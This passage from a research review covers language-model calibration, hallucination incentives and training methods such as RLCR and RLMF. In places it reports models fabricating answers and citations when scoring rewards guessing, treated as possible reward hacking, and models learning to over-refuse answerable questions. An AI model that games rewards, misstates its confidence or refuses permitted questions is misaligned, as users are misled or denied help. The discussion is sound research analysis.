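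This is good evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on an internal assessment and isn't just a habit of speech. But the model may be assessing how plausible the answer looks, which any model trained on a lot of text could do. Kumaran and colleagues describe the assessment as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They also found that steering the model just before it produced the answer had no effect on its stated confidence.

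Combining this method with a comparison between models would help. Gemma could rate its own answers and another model's answers to the same questions without being told whose they were. If its ratings were equally accurate for both, it would be judging plausibility. If they were more accurate for its own answers, even when other models rated both sets equally plausible, it would probably be using information that only Gemma has.

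### A model with a separate novelty detector

In June 2026, Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, described a system that makes these criteria harder to apply. One part compares each object or question with a memory of things that users have taught the system, and gives it a novelty score. Another part, an ordinary vision-language model, writes the reply. The score determines an instruction in the model's prompt:

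| Novelty score | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Answer plainly, using the stored fact |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Suggest an answer but express doubt |
| Above 0.65 | Describe what is visible, say that it is new and ask for an explanation |

When a user explains a new concept, the system stores the explanation and recognises the concept next time. The detector distinguished taught from untaught concepts with an AUROC of 0.966. The model's stated confidence scored 0.618, and a measure based on its token probabilities scored 0.292, which is worse than chance.

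This comparison is biased against the model. "Known" here means that someone taught the concept to the system's memory, which is what the detector checks, but the model's confidence also covers everything it learned in training. If the model answers that it knows a famous place that nobody has taught the system, that answer may well be right, but the test counts it as an error. However, Mouchon reports that the model claimed to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, which is a genuine failure.

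The system as a whole is arguably aware of what it hasn't learned, because its novelty score is a signal about its own memory and changing the score would change the reply. If a user taught it one of two equally strange names, it should answer about that one and ask about the other. A copy with different memories would respond differently to the same question. The detector and the writer are separate networks, but this shouldn't matter, since the features that detect unknown names in Claude are also separate from those that produce the answer.

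One argument against awareness is that the model writing the reply gets information from the memory only through its prompt, which instructs it to sound unsure. Any other model given the same prompt could express the same doubt. Mouchon also chose the thresholds and the three ways of responding, so the system didn't learn to turn novelty into doubt. The 2019 speaker's uncertainty was likewise set by hand, although here the uncertainty at least varies with the input.

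The two answers are partly about different things, the whole system and the model inside it. The system meets the functional definition of awareness for one narrow subject, which is what users have taught it. Following the prompt isn't enough for the model to meet that definition. The system also isn't aware of its ignorance in general, because the score doesn't account for what the model learned in training. If no user had taught it about the Eiffel Tower, the system would, under its rules, say that the tower was new to it, even if the model could name the tower, its architect and the year it opened.

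## How training strengthens or weakens the expression of ignorance

Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments suggested that post-training connects refusals to a familiarity signal that the base model already has. How well this works depends on what the training rewards, and several common rewards encourage guessing.

### Why base models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training document is true. Their clearest example is a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Texts that mention birthdays usually give a date, so a model that imitates them will give one too, even for a person whose birthday was not in its training data.

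They estimate how often this should happen from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next thing will be entirely new. A later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives this bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

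error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion.

The bound doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none, but it would have a large δ, because it would no longer match how often the training text gives an answer. Post-training could teach a model to abstain more often than the training text does, but only if abstaining earns some credit.

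### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. A model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and will still outscore a model that abstains on all of them.

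A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the second of these as 2.) With the 9-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 · 9 = −1 on average. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses the 1-point penalty.

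Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a more helpful reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns apply different penalties to the published percentages.

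| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors as the more cautious model. Under the 1-point penalty, even that model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

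The 2026 paper repeated this comparison and added an instruction to guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to answer. It had therefore tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong, although this may be partly because those questions are hard for any model.

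### Telling models what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and be careful elsewhere. They tested this with four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. These are the scores with a 1-point penalty, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
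|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 14 |

All four models scored higher when they were told the penalty, and they abstained more as it rose. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors: having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points but raised the net score of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rules, the method helped at every penalty, including zero, though at zero the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

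Real users rarely state a penalty, as the paper acknowledges. A model could follow the stated rule in tests and still guess in ordinary conversations. The scoring also does not account for hedged answers like "I would guess 1887".

### Is guessing really a matter of incentives?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account. They argue that it assumes models have some access to what they know, whereas a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns in text. On their view, a low token probability indicates that a pattern is rare, not that the model recognises its own ignorance. Better scoring could at most teach the model another pattern, that of saying "I don't know" in certain contexts. They conclude that only an external system can prevent false answers, such as their "Licensing Oracle", which checks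 claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails.

Part of this argument is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Gemma and Claude, in which changing a familiarity signal changed whether the model declined to answer. A transformer must always output something, but that output can be an admission of ignorance. The oracle's success shows that checking answers against a good database works, but not what a model could do without one.

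Their worry that abstention could be just another learned pattern is more serious, since it describes surface hedging exactly. There is also some evidence that rewards can't teach a model to report every kind of error. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models trained to confess their mistakes learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but not to hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

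Another weakness of the incentive account is that it mostly concerns what developers select for. The arithmetic shows that guessing scores higher than abstaining under accuracy scoring, but not that this is why any particular model guesses. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a related idea, that rewarding well-supported answers in training might encourage models to fabricate citations, because a fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

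Naboulsi compared base models of 8 to 72 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models, but not in the three original base models. It did raise fabrication in a fourth base model added later.

Naboulsi's key test compared questions that have a real but obscure source with questions that have none. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should behave much the same on both. Naboulsi reasoned that if the reward causes the fabrication, behaviour should differ between the two, because an honest answer would cite a source in the first case and admit there is none in the second. The predicted difference didn't appear in the first 12 model versions or after Naboulsi added three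 more. The models may simply have been following the instruction to cite sources, which could explain the main results. Naboulsi notes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether the reward is the cause.

### Training on answers the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess, without scoring its answers. Suppose a developer writes correct answers to 1,000 questions and trains a model to reproduce them. If the model already knows an answer, the example mostly teaches it to state what it knows. If it doesn't, the example teaches it to give a specific name or date it has no basis for when its familiarity signal is weak. With enough such examples, the model may learn to do this for every unfamiliar question, even though every answer in the training set was correct.

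Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied the effect of fine-tuning a model on new information in 2024. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as an initial fall in hallucinations followed by a rise, so a developer who stopped early would see only the fall. Developers now have responses to this problem, including careful filtering of training data, which Yona and colleagues list among the standard ways to reduce hallucinations, and training a model to decline questions, as with Llama 3.

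### Why "I don't know" labels go out of date

Whether "I don't know" is the right answer to a question depends on what the model knows, which can change during training. This makes it hard to choose examples that teach a model to admit ignorance.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions, finds that it can answer 600, and writes "I don't know" as the training answer for the other 400. As training continues, the model learns 100 of the missing facts and forgets 50 of the ones it knew. The training answers for those 150 questions no longer match what the model knows. A hundred of them teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it can now answer, and 50 teach it to state facts it no longer knows.

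Reusing the dataset for a larger model is worse. If the larger model can answer 300 of the 400 questions, three-quarters of the refusal examples train it to refuse questions it can answer. All 400 questions are still obscure, so the easiest pattern to learn is to refuse obscure questions. The larger model could then seem modest without using its own familiarity signal.

Base models rarely express doubt, so they need examples to learn the phrases, but any fixed set of examples reflects what a particular model could answer at one moment. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. They also warn that training a model to refuse questions about rare things often makes it avoid answering questions about common ones. A test of such training should therefore include questions that the model could answer beforehand.

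Developers can regenerate the labels as the model changes. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers during training and a program scores them. The score depends on what the model can do at that point.

### How rewards make models overconfident

Reinforcement learning can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a base model is unsure between two years for many events. It gives the first year 60% of the time and the second 40%, and each is right that often. Its average accuracy is 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gave the first year, its accuracy would be 0.60. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the model to give the first year every time. Repeated sampling would then show no uncertainty, although the model would still be wrong 40% of the time.

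Training on human preferences can have a similar effect if raters consistently favour one answer, and it can also directly reward a confident tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that if a reward model, the program that stands in for human raters, scores confidence and length above accuracy, training will favour detailed fabrications. It adds that language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers even when those answers contain errors.

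Yona and colleagues describe growing evidence that base models have well-calibrated uncertainty and that post-training makes it worse. How much worse depends on how one measures confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which models trained on human preferences expressed their confidence more accurately in words than through their token probabilities. Such a model may still be able to estimate whether it is right, even if its token probabilities have become less informative.

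Reasoning training usually rewards only correct final answers, so the calculation above applies directly. That calculation is also consistent with AbstentionBench, which found that reasoning models abstain less often.

### A reward for stating the right confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward used in reasoning training. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

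R = y − (q − y)²

The second part is the Brier score. A right answer given with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 0.1 confidence loses only 0.01.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so answers more likely to be right earn more. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a perfect Brier score but earns a reward of 0.

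Not every scoring rule works, because some can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

This reward is closely related to the penalties for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a system that answers whenever q is at least t, scoring 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the earlier penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t. Integrating the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives qy − q²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR in effect scores each answer at every threshold, so no one has to choose a single penalty.

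Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs of evidence. They had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
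|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68 on the other sets means that the model varied its confidence from question to question in an informative way, rather than just lowering it everywhere. A new habit of speech can't easily explain this.

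The researchers also tested how much of the improvement came from writing about uncertainty. When they asked the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. So most of the improvement came from the reward, and analysing uncertainty helped little without it.

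RLCR may have improved the model's ability to report its uncertainty more than its ability to detect it. In the model trained only to answer correctly, stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, but the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. That model already contained the information, and RLCR taught a similar model to state something like it. On the other datasets, token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.60, so RLCR either strengthened the signal or taught the model to use it better.

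It is also unclear whether the RLCR model detects its own ignorance. A separate classifier that read the questions and the other model's solutions reached 0.66 on HotpotQA, so another model may be able to find much of the signal in the text alone. Some HotpotQA questions are also recognisably difficult because the prompt lacks the evidence needed to answer them. The six other datasets were new only in the sense that the confidence training did not use them, and none tests the model on subjects absent from its pretraining.

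The model always gives an answer, so it can't refuse a question it could answer correctly. But it remained overconfident on unfamiliar question sets, and sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

For a version trained on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Compared with RLCR alone, this reduced calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18 but also cut accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

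### Training hedges to match repeated answers

RLCR rewards a model for predicting whether it is right. Two other methods instead train it to express how consistent its answers are, which is the faithfulness described earlier.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (2025), by Bryan Eikema and colleagues, uses supervised examples to train models to express uncertainty. The target answers, written with fixed sentence templates, include a hedge that reflects how well the model's sampled answers agree. Because the labels come from the model's own samples, they start out accurate, but they can become inaccurate as training changes the model.

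*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, from June 2026, describes a method called RLMF. The model first learns to give a confidence score after each sentence. It then trains on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set about popular and obscure entities. For each question it writes several responses, and a program estimates each sentence's true consistency by sampling. The reward is higher when the stated scores match these estimates, and it also has terms for correctness, calibration and keeping to the format.

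The unusual step is that the model must also predict how well its scores match. If F is the share of sentences with an accurate score and F̂ is the model's prediction of that share, then

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

Training reinforces a response according to its advantage, which is how much better it is than the other responses to the same question. If a response is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the part of its advantage that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose two responses each have a faithfulness score F of 0.9 and a faithfulness advantage of 0.2. If the model predicted an F of 0.9 for the first, Z is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.4. If it predicted 0.1 for the second, Z is 0.36 and the advantage becomes 0.27.

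The researchers compared the methods on ten datasets, using a revised faithfulness score from 0 to 1:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

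Supervised tuning helped a little but greatly reduced Qwen's accuracy. Llama's score rose by 0.15 on mathematics problems and by only 0.09 on PopQA, the training set, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' statement that the benefits were largely confined to questions like those in training. A more serious weakness is that the tuned models did badly when their sampled answers disagreed most, which is when hedging matters. These figures also come from a rival team's implementation of the method.

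After training on PopQA alone, RLMF had a faithfulness score of at least 0.81 on every dataset, including mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt, averaged 0.70. The average alone isn't decisive, because a model that always hedged moderately could do well on the older version of the score. RLMF's stated confidence also matched how consistent its sampled answers were at all levels, which is better evidence.

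RLMF trains on the questions for which the model rated its own hedging as most or least faithful. When the researchers picked questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. In Llama, adding the self-prediction made consistency a worse guide to correctness, raising the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. The main results don't include how often the trained models refused questions they could answer, so the accuracy figures are the only check on that.

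RLMF produces numerical scores, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer with hedges that match them. Human raters preferred these hedges to the supervised method's repetitive phrases at least 95% of the time, and faithfulness stayed at 0.82 to 0.83. The natural wording can't be used to judge the trained model's awareness, because Gemini chose the words.

The scores are better evidence because they seem to carry real information about how the model would answer if asked again, so RLMF changed more than the model's wording. This information could come from the model's own internal state, or the model could have learned which questions tend to produce inconsistent answers from cues such as rare names or long calculations. Success on mathematics after training on PopQA rules out a rule based only on rare names, but not a more general sense of difficulty. A comparison like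 Binder and colleagues', with a second model trained on the same scores, would help settle this.
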